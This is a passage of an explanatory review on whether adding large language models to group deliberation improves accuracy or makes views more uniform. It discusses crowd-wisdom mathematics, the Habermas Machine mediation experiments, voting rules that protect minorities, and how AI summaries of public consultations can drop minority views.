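# Does Adding AI to Group Deliberation Improve Judgment or Make It More Uniform?

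## What makes a group's judgment good, and where can an AI enter?

Group deliberation is discussion in which members exchange reasons before they judge or decide, as in juries, medical boards, company committees and citizens' assemblies. Some of these groups now deliberate with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to interpret and produce language. Members ask an LLM for advice, accept its suggestions as they type, read its summary of what everyone said, or vote on a statement it drafted. Researchers have begun to measure whether this makes the judgments of groups better and whether it makes them more alike. Both can happen at once, for example when all of a group's members learn the right answer, so greater uniformity is not always bad.

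The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter, and Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the middle estimate of a crowd can come closer to the truth than the estimates of experts. Later writers called this the wisdom of crowds. The mathematics behind it applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or the number of coins in a jar. For these questions, a good judgment is an accurate one, and group accuracy is how close the group's final answer comes to the known correct one. Questions of value, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, have no correct answer to measure against, so a good judgment has to mean something else, perhaps that members heard the range of positions and can give reasons for their conclusions.

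### Why an average can beat the people in it

Three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. They say 80, 100 and 130. Their mean is 103.3, closer to the truth than two of the three, because the low guess and the high guess partly cancel. An exact relation fixes how much cancels:

squared error of the group mean = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity has a narrow meaning here. It is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean, which statisticians call the variance.

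| Estimate | Squared error (truth = 100) | Squared distance from the mean (103.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 544.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 130 | 900 | 711.1 |
| Average | 433.3 | 422.2 |

The difference, 433.3 − 422.2, is 11.1, the square of the mean's own error of 3.33. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) call this identity the "diversity prediction theorem" and describe its proof as elementary. The proof splits each person's error into two parts, the person's distance from the group mean and the mean's distance from the truth, then squares and averages. The cross terms vanish because the distances above the mean balance those below it. Since diversity is never negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. Individual members can still be closer to the truth than the mean, as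 the person who said 100 is. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) report estimation experiments with groups of 40 in which, on average, 35% of people came closer to the truth than their group's mean.

A new estimate changes both terms on the right of the identity, so adding diversity does not necessarily reduce the group's error. If the third person says 160 instead of 130, diversity rises from 422.2 to 1,155.6, but average individual error rises by more, from 433.3 to 1,333.3, and the squared error of the mean rises from 11.1 to 177.8. If the original three all adopt their mean, 103.3, diversity falls to zero and average individual error falls from 433.3 to 11.1, but the group's error stays at 11.1. Romaniega (2023), a critic of the theorems that people cite in favour of diverse groups, writes of the "asymmetric role"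 of ability and diversity. The example illustrates this asymmetry, since a group must be accurate if all its members are, whereas a very diverse group can be arbitrarily wrong.

Engineers who average the outputs of several neural networks face the same tradeoff. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* covers nearly 600 such ensembles. Methods that increased diversity while reducing the members' accuracy could help ensembles of small networks, but they harmed ensembles of the large networks that practitioners mostly use.

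The identity also depends on squaring the errors. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a class whose students have all missed a problem in the same direction, and a professor who deducts the square root of each miss from the grade. Suppose two students' answers are 1 and 9 too high. Separately they lose 1 and 3 points, or 2 on average. If both hand in the average of their answers, which is 5 too high, each loses 2.24. Averaging hurts them, but they would still clearly be right to talk the problem over first. The essay concludes that the value of conversation cannot come from averaging. That seems correct, and it limits what the identity can show about deliberation, because people who argue may find out why they were wrong, and a formula over fixed estimates cannot account for that.

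### What shared errors cost

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between people. Suppose the three had said 128, 130 and 132. Diversity would be 2.7, average individual squared error 902.7 and the group's squared error 900, so asking three people instead of one would have helped little. People who read the same newspaper or ask the same chatbot may make similar errors in this way. Members' errors are independent when knowing one member's error doesn't help predict another's. The error correlation r measures how far errors depart from independence. It is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they always match.

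The cost of correlation has a simple formula. Let n people give estimates that scatter around the truth with the same variance σ², and let the errors of any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the sum is then n variances plus n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With r = 0 this is the familiar σ²/n, and doubling the group halves the variance. With any positive r the group performs like a smaller group of independent people:

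effective number of independent judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

A hundred people with r = 0.2 are equivalent to 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent judges. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number approaches 1/r, here 5, as n grows. A committee of five is equivalent to 2.8 independent judges at r = 0.2 and only 1.5 at r = 0.6.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that estimates centre on the truth. When people tend to err in the same direction, averaging more estimates doesn't remove the shared error. When Lorenz and colleagues asked students for the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, the typical estimate was 338 kilometres, while the true length is 734.

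### Majority votes

When a question has two possible answers, a group can take a majority vote instead of an average. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters err independently and that each is right with the same probability p, greater than one half. Under those conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters, 83.7% with five, and 92.2% with eleven. If p is below one half, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. When three voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

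Practitioners usually relax the independence condition a little. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) name two requirements for majority voting: individual accuracy above chance, and errors that are not highly correlated. If voters always err together, a thousand are no more reliable than one. They also model a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person breaks ties. This procedure can beat both the AI alone and a vote of three people when correlations are low, but it cannot beat both when people and AI make nearly identical decisions.

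Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply the theorem to someone who asks several AI systems the same question. Suppose three advisers, each right 70% of the time, give the same answer. If they err independently, the answer has about a 93% chance of being right under their formula. If they are in effect copies of one another, the chance is only 70%. The user sees three matching answers either way and cannot tell which case applies. Good advisers should sometimes disagree if they are independent. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for when such splits occur less often than independence would predict. After allowing for easy questions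 and unequal advisers, a dissent deficit is evidence that the advisers depend on each other.

### Discussion destroys independence too

People can lose their independence of judgment without AI. When someone adjusts an estimate toward a colleague's, their errors become correlated. An AI-assisted group should therefore be compared with people who talk to each other as well as with an ideal panel of isolated judges. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière explain that discussion tends to reduce the diversity and independence that averaging and voting rely on, yet discussion in small groups makes individual answers more accurate. Three experiments show how much depends on the form the influence takes.

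Lorenz and colleagues tested the mildest form of influence, in which people only see one another's estimates. They seated 144 students in Zurich in closed cubicles, twelve to a session, and paid them for accurate answers to questions such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006 (the answer was 198). Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the mean of all twelve estimates, all the estimates in full, or, in the control condition, nothing. Among students who saw others' estimates, the answers converged and confidence rose, but the group's error barely changed. The correct answer also tended to lie closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates. Counting outward from the middle, it took roughly one more estimate on each side to bracket the correct answer than in the control condition.

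The word "undermine" in their title is stronger than this result justifies. Diversity fell while the group's error stayed the same, so by the identity the students' average individual error must have fallen. But the students, and anyone who relies on the panel, lost the warning that wide disagreement gives. The choice of average also mattered. A few enormous guesses pulled the plain mean for the murder question up to 838, so Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which averages logarithms and gave 174. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls Lorenz and colleagues' null result surprising, given earlier evidence that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improves accuracy.

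Becker and colleagues tested how a group's accuracy depends on who influences whom. They placed people in networks of 40 and had them estimate, for example, the calories in a meal or the candies in a jar. Everyone answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of the people linked to them and revised their own. In the decentralized networks, each person had four neighbours. Over 13 trials, the spread of estimates in these networks shrank from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations. Even so, the error of the group mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62, with an improvement in 12 of the 13 trials. The likely reason is that people who were far off revised more than people who were nearly right, so the accurate members pulled the mean toward them. In the star networks, one person was linked to everyone else, and the group followed that person. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's estimate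 lay in the direction of the truth and rose by 19% when it lay the other way, with no reliable gain overall.

*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that ordinary conversation may be closer to the star than to the even network, because talkative or persuasive people gain extra influence in informal discussion, as if everyone had a link to them. But the effect of centralization also depends on how people's estimates are distributed before they influence one another. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues found this by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022).

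In both experiments people exchanged numbers but no reasons. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people talk. At a live event, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight, and finally answered all eight again alone. Averaging the consensus answers of four groups gave 49.2% less error than averaging the initial answers of 1,400 individuals. Individual answers improved too, by 31%. On the questions that nobody had discussed, answering a second time improved the crowd's average by less than 3%.

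The consensus of one or two groups was no better than a plain average of five or ten independent answers, so the gain came from combining several separate debates. Navajas and colleagues have only indirect evidence that reasoning produced the gain. Seven simple rules for combining the initial estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident person, were all less accurate than the groups. In a follow-up, 100 people rated six descriptions of how they had reached agreement, and "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored highest, at 7.7 out of 10. People may overstate how much they reasoned, but the failure of the simple rules makes their report believable. Other teams have since replicated the main result in several settings.

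### Three things called homogenization

Writers on AI and groups use "homogenization" for at least three kinds of loss of variety, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Convergence within a group means that its members' positions move closer together, whether or not they move toward the truth. Lorenz and colleagues measured this, and so does any study that asks people for their opinions before and after a discussion.

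Similarity across groups, which is measured by comparing whole groups, can differ from similarity within them. In the crowd that Navajas and colleagues studied, discussion reduced the variance of answers within groups but increased it between groups, since each group of five settled on its own view and some of those views were more extreme than the average of the members' initial answers. Averaging the answers of people from different groups gave 26% less error than averaging those of the same number of people from complete groups. The opposite pattern is also possible. A thousand committees could each have a lively range of opinion and still all reach the same decision for the same reasons because they consulted the same model. Someone who studied only one committee would not see that the others had reached the same decision.

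Errors are correlated when group members tend to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction. Two doctors may differ in style, vocabulary and confidence and still miss the same tumours. Two doctors who are always right also always agree, but they have no errors to share. An experiment with groups of only LLMs suggests that shared errors may limit what a group gains from discussion. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models from different companies into a chat and had them agree on estimates such as the number of disks in a jar. The models' consensus was more accurate than the average of their separate answers, with a mean squared error of 0.164 against 0.195 on a logarithmic scale. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from the same kind of discussion. Copies probably make the same mistakes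 and so have little to correct in each other, although the experiment does not isolate that mechanism.

The last of these senses does not apply to questions of value, because without a correct answer there are no errors to correlate. Convergence and similarity across groups can still be measured, but neither counts as a gain or a loss by itself. Lorenz and colleagues presume that herding is stronger on attitudes than on facts. Their experiment could not test this because it asked factual questions and paid for accuracy.

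### Where an AI can enter

An AI adviser is an AI that one member consults in private. Berger and colleagues note that most research on people and AI has studied this arrangement, which comes closest to the star network in Becker and colleagues' experiment. If all the members consult one model, it occupies the centre of the network, but unlike the central person in that experiment, it need not receive anyone's estimate. Its errors then enter everyone's answer and averaging cannot remove them, so advice can make the group less accurate even when it improves each member's accuracy. The effect depends largely on whether members weigh the AI's reasons or defer to it, adopting its judgment because the AI gave it.

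A writing aid also works with one member at a time, but it helps with wording. It suggests the next few words, or rewrites a comment to make it clearer or more polite. Even if it gives no verdict on the question under discussion, a phrase it suggests can contain an argument. The other members read only the finished comment, so they may mistake that argument for the writer's independent thought.

The remaining roles act on the group's shared discussion. An AI facilitator manages the discussion without giving an answer. It invites quiet members to speak, keeps the group on topic or asks someone to explain a claim. If informal talk resembles a star with the loudest person at its centre, a facilitator that spreads speaking time could move the group toward the even network, in which influence helped. It could also hurry people into agreement. A summarizer condenses what members have said, either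 for the members themselves or for officials who weren't present. It adds no opinion, but anyone who relies on the summary will miss the positions it leaves out. Facilitators often summarize too, so the two roles overlap.

An AI mediator intervenes the most in a group's deliberation. It collects the members' views and drafts a group statement meant to express what they hold in common and win their agreement. Members then typically rate the draft, criticize it or choose among several versions. Mediation is mostly used for questions of value, where members want a text they can all accept and there is no answer key. A count of endorsements can't show whether a statement that everyone endorses reflects common ground the members had failed to see or smooth wording over a disagreement that is still there.

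## What happens when an AI writes the group's common statement?

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The machine copies the method of a caucus mediator, who meets each party in private before proposing terms. Group members never write to one another and learn about each other's views only from the machine's statements, so those statements have to replace the exchange of reasons in ordinary deliberation.

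### From five opinions to one statement

A group usually has five members, and one question takes them about fifteen minutes.

1. Each member reads a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. An LLM reads all the opinions and writes sixteen candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model, called the reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the sixteen candidates.
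4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the machine keeps only the winner. It repeats this simulated election until it has four winners to show the group.
5. The members rate and rank the four statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the selected statement. The machine runs its simulated elections again with the critiques added, the members rank the revised statements, and each member finally chooses between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

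Each session covers three questions. Before and after the session, members rate how much they agree with a position on each question, such as that taxes are too high. They know that an algorithm writes the statements.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind LLM, further trained on data from 2,473 people. The writing model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality, and the reward model learned from their rankings. A later account of the system, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. Much of the system's success therefore comes from predicting which of many drafts a particular group will like.

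The votes are counted with the Schulze method, under which a statement wins if it beats every other one in head-to-head majority votes. Sometimes no statement does, as when nine people prefer A to B by 7–2, B to C by 6–3, and C to A by 5–4. The method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. A beats C through B with a strength of 6, while C beats A directly with a strength of 5, so A wins. Tessler and colleagues chose this method because near-identical candidates cannot split the vote. An LLM that writes sixteen drafts from the same five opinions is likely to produce several that are almost the same.

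### What the members preferred

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and received a bonus for each statement that their group liked best. In every round, the group saw one statement by its mediator and one by the machine. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

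That margin is modest, given that the human mediators were ordinary participants with no professional experience. This experiment also had no critique phase, so it compared only first drafts. A human mediator who could read critiques and revise might have done better or worse. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after a correction for length. A group of 155 outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine had a clearer advantage in speed, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

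The critiques improved the statements. In the three main cohorts, members preferred the revision to the first draft between 64% and 68% of the time. People may favour a text they have put more work into, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 50 groups to rule this out. All the members wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They ranked that version's statements higher, even after the researchers corrected for length. This is probably the most convincing result in the paper, because the members had put the same effort into both sets of statements and saw them at the same stage.

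None of these experiments measured accuracy, because the questions were about policy and values. But many policy opinions rest on factual beliefs, which the machine does not check. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. For example, if a group misunderstands how the asylum system works, the machine could write a clear and popular statement that repeats the mistake.

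Critics have also questioned what the endorsements measure. An article in Communications of the ACM objects that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and endorsement but left out the social side of deliberation, such as mutual respect, which it says requires people to engage with one another directly. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* briefly summarizes a letter to *Science* in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. If so, participants endorsed the statements partly because they thought a machine wrote them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same statements and telling one group that a person wrote them.

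### How far opinions moved

Tessler and colleagues also measured convergence, using an index they call group agreement: the share of members who agree with a position minus the share who disagree. If 80% agree and 20% disagree, the index is 60 points. In the three main cohorts, which had 1,692 participants in 349 groups, the index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about eight on average. In the first cohort, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

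An average rise of eight points is small. In a group of five with no neutral members, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises the index by 40 points, so eight points corresponds to about one such switch for every five group discussions. Participants reported somewhat more movement than this, perhaps because people can move toward the others without changing sides. They said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%.

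Reading other people's opinions did not have this effect. In a comparison cohort of 372 people in 75 groups, members rated one another's written opinions but saw no group statement. Their agreement index changed by −0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This result rules out the simplest explanation, that people converge once they know what the others think. It also contrasts with the estimation experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, in which students converged after seeing only one another's numbers. A stranger's estimate of a border's length is probably harder to disregard than a stranger's paragraph on immigration, especially when people are paid for accuracy.

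However, members of the comparison cohort, unlike those in the main cohorts, read no synthesis of their views, wrote no critiques and never voted on a common text. Any of these steps could have caused the convergence in the main cohorts, and a person can carry out all of them. Tessler and colleagues found that members converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that caucus mediation itself may be the cause, rather than anything distinctive about the AI. This evidence is weak, because the analysis was exploratory and members in those rounds had also read the machine's statement. Still, no experiment in the paper shows that an AI mediator makes people converge more than a human mediator using the same procedure. The AI does clearly make the procedure cheap enough to run for any group at any time.

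### Fair wording and a growing majority

A group can become more united because the minority gives way, because the majority does, or because both move toward the middle. About 77% of the rounds in the main cohorts began with some disagreement, so Tessler and colleagues could check which side grew. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Members' ratings also moved toward the majority's position on average.

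These percentages understate the drift toward the majority, because majorities have more members who could switch sides. In a group split four to one, four people could join the minority but only one could join the majority. If everyone were equally likely to switch, minorities would grow more often than majorities. The average minority made up 29% of its group. If each recorded change came from one person switching, a minority member was roughly three times as likely to switch as a majority member.

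The text of the statements showed no such tilt. Tessler and colleagues used a text encoder, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They encoded a sentence agreeing with the position and one disagreeing with it, drew a line between the two, and located every opinion and group statement along this line. Then they estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in determining where the group statement fell. The weight was 0.29 in first drafts, equal to the minority's average share of the members, and rose to 0.36 after the critiques. This is probably because the first draft suits the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves toward the objectors.

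So a statement can give the minority more than its share of the text while the minority itself shrinks. This may be harmless if members of the minority changed their minds because they met good arguments in a text that treated their view with respect. But they may instead have inferred from the statement that they were outnumbered, and gone along with the majority. The weights can't show which happened, because they measure what is in the text, not why people changed their positions. They are also rough, since an opinion's location on the line accounts for only about 41% of the variation in its writer's own rating. And they come from a system that was trained to win endorsement and that let members object to its drafts, so they don't show how much space ordinary AI summaries give to minority views.

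Tessler and colleagues tested whether members moved toward the majority simply because they saw more statements on its side. They found no relation between the share of such statements in a round and the members' movement. They conclude that the contents of the statements caused the movement, but this does not follow, because the null result weakens only one explanation and leaves several others, including pressure to conform.

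### Separate groups that moved the same way

The main cohorts came from an online recruitment platform and discussed many different questions. For a more realistic test, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects members for citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. These people met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally includes. Agreement within groups rose much as it had in the main cohorts. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them separate groups tended to move in the same direction.

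| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but chance could explain that change. The analysis was exploratory and covered nine questions, so a few shifts may be due to chance. The statistical evidence is strong for prisons and asylum, but Tessler and colleagues call it marginal for the other three.

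The groups had no contact with each other, but the same machine wrote all their statements. If its statements favored fewer prisoners or more asylum, they could have moved dozens of groups in that direction while each group believed it had found its own common ground. Alternatively, people who think about prisons for fifteen minutes may tend to reach the same view without the machine's help. No assembly discussed the same nine questions with human mediators, which would have helped separate these explanations.

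Tessler and colleagues tested statistically whether bias in the model was shifting people's opinions. For each group and question, they counted the machine's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If bias was moving people, groups that received more of these statements should have moved further toward agreement. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07). They take this as evidence that bias in the model did not cause the shifts.

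The test is too weak to support that conclusion. A standard error of 0.07 leaves room for any effect between about −0.03 and 0.25. If both quantities are proportions, as their descriptions suggest, the upper end would mean that moving from no agree-leaning statements to only agree-leaning ones changes the minds of an extra quarter of the group. That would be larger than the shifts in the table, which are between 5 and 15 points. The test is also poorly suited to detecting a uniform bias. If the model slanted its statements on prisons equally for every group, the groups would not differ in their exposure, and only a comparison across the nine questions could reveal the slant. Finally, the test measures which side a statement is on but not which arguments it contains, and a statement at the group's median could still present one side's case more persuasively. The cause of the common shifts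 will remain unknown until someone builds mediators that lean in different directions and assigns groups to them at random.

### A veto for minorities

The revised statements gave minorities extra weight on average across many groups, but the voting rule doesn't guarantee this for any particular group. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze method is majoritarian and so may be the wrong rule for finding common ground. For example, three members of a five-person group might rank three statements A, B, C, while the other two rank them B, C, A. A wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, even though two members rank it last and nobody ranks B last.

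Chooi and colleagues propose a different standard, the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in the early 1980s. It is the set of statements that no coalition of members can block. Every coalition can block a share of the statements roughly equal to its share of the group. Specifically, a coalition with a share t of the members can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains more than 1 − t of all the available statements. In the example with five members, the two dissenters are 40% of the group, and both prefer two of the three statements to A. Two thirds is more than 60%, so they can block A. All five members prefer B to C, so together they can block C, which leaves only B in the core.

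How much protection this gives depends on how many statements are available. In the final vote of the Habermas Machine, five people choose among four statements. A lone dissenter could block a statement only by preferring more than 80% of the statements to it, which is impossible because the other three make up only 75%. Two dissenters could block a statement if both ranked it last. In the simulated elections, which have sixteen candidate statements, even a lone dissenter could block the three they ranked lowest. But a reward model predicts the rankings in those elections, so the veto would protect only members whose preferences it predicts correctly.

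An LLM can write an unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues measure a set of statements by how likely the model is to produce them. This gives weight to clones, or near-identical statements, whereas Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method to keep clones from affecting the result. Suppose a model produces 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult while treating the neutral summaries as interchangeable. The Schulze method counts the 99 neutral summaries as if they were one, so the insult wins. Under the veto core, any coalition larger than 1% that prefers the neutral summaries can block it. A simple procedure comes close to this standard with high probability. It draws many statements from the model, then repeatedly asks a randomly chosen member to strike out the remaining statement they like least, until only one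 is left. The number of statements and questions needed depends on how closely the result must meet the standard, but not on the size of the population.

It is less clear how often the Schulze method fails. Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules on six political topics using simulated voters, each an LLM playing a person with a given background. They scored each winning statement by the fraction of voters one would have to ignore so that no coalition could block it. On abortion, the average was 0.0108 for the Schulze method, 0.0008 for a rule designed to satisfy the veto core, and 0.0865 for plurality voting, in which the statement with the most first choices wins. The Schulze method's score was more than ten times that of the best rule, but still only about 1% of voters. Choosing a majoritarian rule may matter little in typical cases but a great deal in a bitterly divided group, where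 people most want a mediator.

The same simulations suggest that the choice of writer can matter more than the choice of rule. When Chooi and colleagues had an LLM write a common-ground statement directly from twenty sample statements, the result scored well with a mixed population. With only conservative voters, its score on abortion was 0.2313 (lower is better), worse than the 0.1751 for a statement picked at random. Giving the LLM descriptions of the voters improved the score to 0.1065, still far worse than the veto rule's 0.0013. The voters were simulated, and real conservatives may react differently. But the result fits the worry about the virtual assembly, because a model may write a statement that doesn't reflect the middle of the actual group.

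Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that designers can replace the Habermas Machine's voting rule without rebuilding the rest, and could choose a rule that amplifies minority voices, so the objection applies to only one component. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) goes further, with methods that try to make the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. It takes its scenarios from the Habermas Machine's data, but its main measure is the probability a language model assigns to each statement given a member's opinion, which is a poor substitute for asking the members.

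### What has followed since 2024

The Habermas Machine's models are now several generations old. Tessler and colleagues found that their specially trained Chinchilla models performed better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger, newer model that they had only prompted. Later projects have mostly used general-purpose LLMs without special training. Current models surely write better than Chinchilla did, but any political leanings they have may differ from Chinchilla's, so even a convincing bias test from 2024 would not show that current models are unbiased. No independent team appears to have repeated the main experiments with new groups of people, so the figures for preference, convergence and drift come from one system, tested by the people who built it.

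Several projects have extended the idea. In the one with the highest stakes, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders looked for common demands between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. An algorithm then selected those with support on all sides, mainly by scoring each statement by its approval in the group that liked it least. If 95% of one side and 40% of the other approve, the score is 40, so a large majority on one side cannot outvote the other. An LLM from OpenAI's GPT-4 series, instructed to keep the participants' own words, merged the selected statements into a few clear ones. Human experts reviewed the results before the final vote.

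At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with every one of the final statements, which included joint demands to world leaders. This shows that people in a violent conflict can accept a text that an AI helped write. We can't tell whether the AI was necessary, because there was no comparison group and the participants already worked for peace. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, not research.

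*Supernotes* (2024) also supports choosing among drafts by predicting people's reactions. It studies the notes that users of the social network X write to correct misleading posts. An LLM drafts notes that combine the existing ones, and a simulated jury of raters picks the best draft. Participants found the winning notes more helpful than plain LLM summaries 61.5% of the time. The same component drafted the plain summaries, so the difference reflects the simulated jury, in line with what Tessler, Evans and colleagues report about the simulated election.

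A group can also use several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a method that produces a slate of statements, each meant to represent an equal share of the population. On abortion in the United States, the slate had five statements, three clearly pro-choice and one clearly pro-life. A slate keeps the disagreement visible, which would suit critics who doubt that consensus is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites one such critic, Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of deliberation.

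In the newest systems, AI also takes the members' part in the deliberation. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews a user, remembers the answers, and then joins deliberations on the user's behalf. The agents write opinions and candidate statements and rank the candidates, and the Schulze method selects the winner. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 on a scale where 1 means identical. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Users can correct what their agent wrote, but only 8 of 91 had ever done so. The Habermas Machine used a model to write the statement from people's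 own opinions, whereas the opinions in Habermolt may already lean toward what the model would say by default.

Low and colleagues also found that popular statements tend to be vague. They compared ten ways of producing a statement and had two LLMs judge the results. The statement that won under the Schulze voting method was the most representative, but the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being concrete enough to act on. A statement from a single LLM told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Whether being specific made a statement less popular depended on the judge. When choosing between the specific statement and a plain baseline on behalf of each agent, one judge picked the specific statement for only 26% of the agents and the other picked it for 87%.

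Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They first had AI agents, each representing a simulated person, discuss how to govern swarms of AI systems while another AI drafted the common policy. In 1,000 deliberations, the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Disagreement appeared when the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Simulated people may be easier to please than real ones, but the contrast still suggests that high endorsement of a written statement is weak evidence of agreement when the statement doesn't require anyone to give something up.

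The budget task also showed that an AI writer doesn't weigh everyone equally. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, agents told to write longer messages or cooperate less pulled the final budget closer to the preferences they represented. So did agents that spoke later in the discussion. A member who learned this could gain influence without offering a better argument.

In a final, preregistered experiment, 746 people tried three ways of contributing to a budget. They could join a discussion with four AI agents, send an agent to speak for them, or give their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent came second, and closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between the single AI and direct participation. Participants revised their views more when they spoke for themselves than when an agent spoke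 for them. No group contained more than one human, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat each other's views.

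## Do AI summaries keep minority views?

Members of a group can reject a statement that misrepresents them, and some AI facilitators summarize during a discussion, when members can still object. But people who comment in a public consultation often don't see the summary before officials do. Most of its readers took no part in the consultation, and few of them will search the original comments for arguments the summary omits.

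In Canada's recent consultation on its national AI strategy, 11,383 people sent in more than 64,600 responses, according to *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026). The government sorted the responses with several LLMs, and staff reviewed the results at multiple stages. The two official summaries that Mahajan studied were six sentences long. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), who favour AI-assisted deliberation in *Position*, count this kind of synthesis among its main benefits because it replaces teams who would otherwise read and sort thousands of contributions. They also warn that LLM summaries often under-represent minority viewpoints.

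### How a view gets lost

The simplest method is to paste all the comments into one prompt and ask an LLM for an overall summary. This method doesn't check whether the summary reflects each comment. A six-sentence summary can't include a thousand distinct points, so the model has to merge some and omit others, and it tends to keep what many comments repeat. That is reasonable for a summary, but it makes an argument that only a few people made more likely to be left out. Models may also make less use of comments in the middle of a long prompt than of those near the beginning or end. Even when the summary includes a minority view, it can weaken it. "My shop will close within a year" might become "some participants raised economic concerns", which leaves out the reason an official might have acted on.

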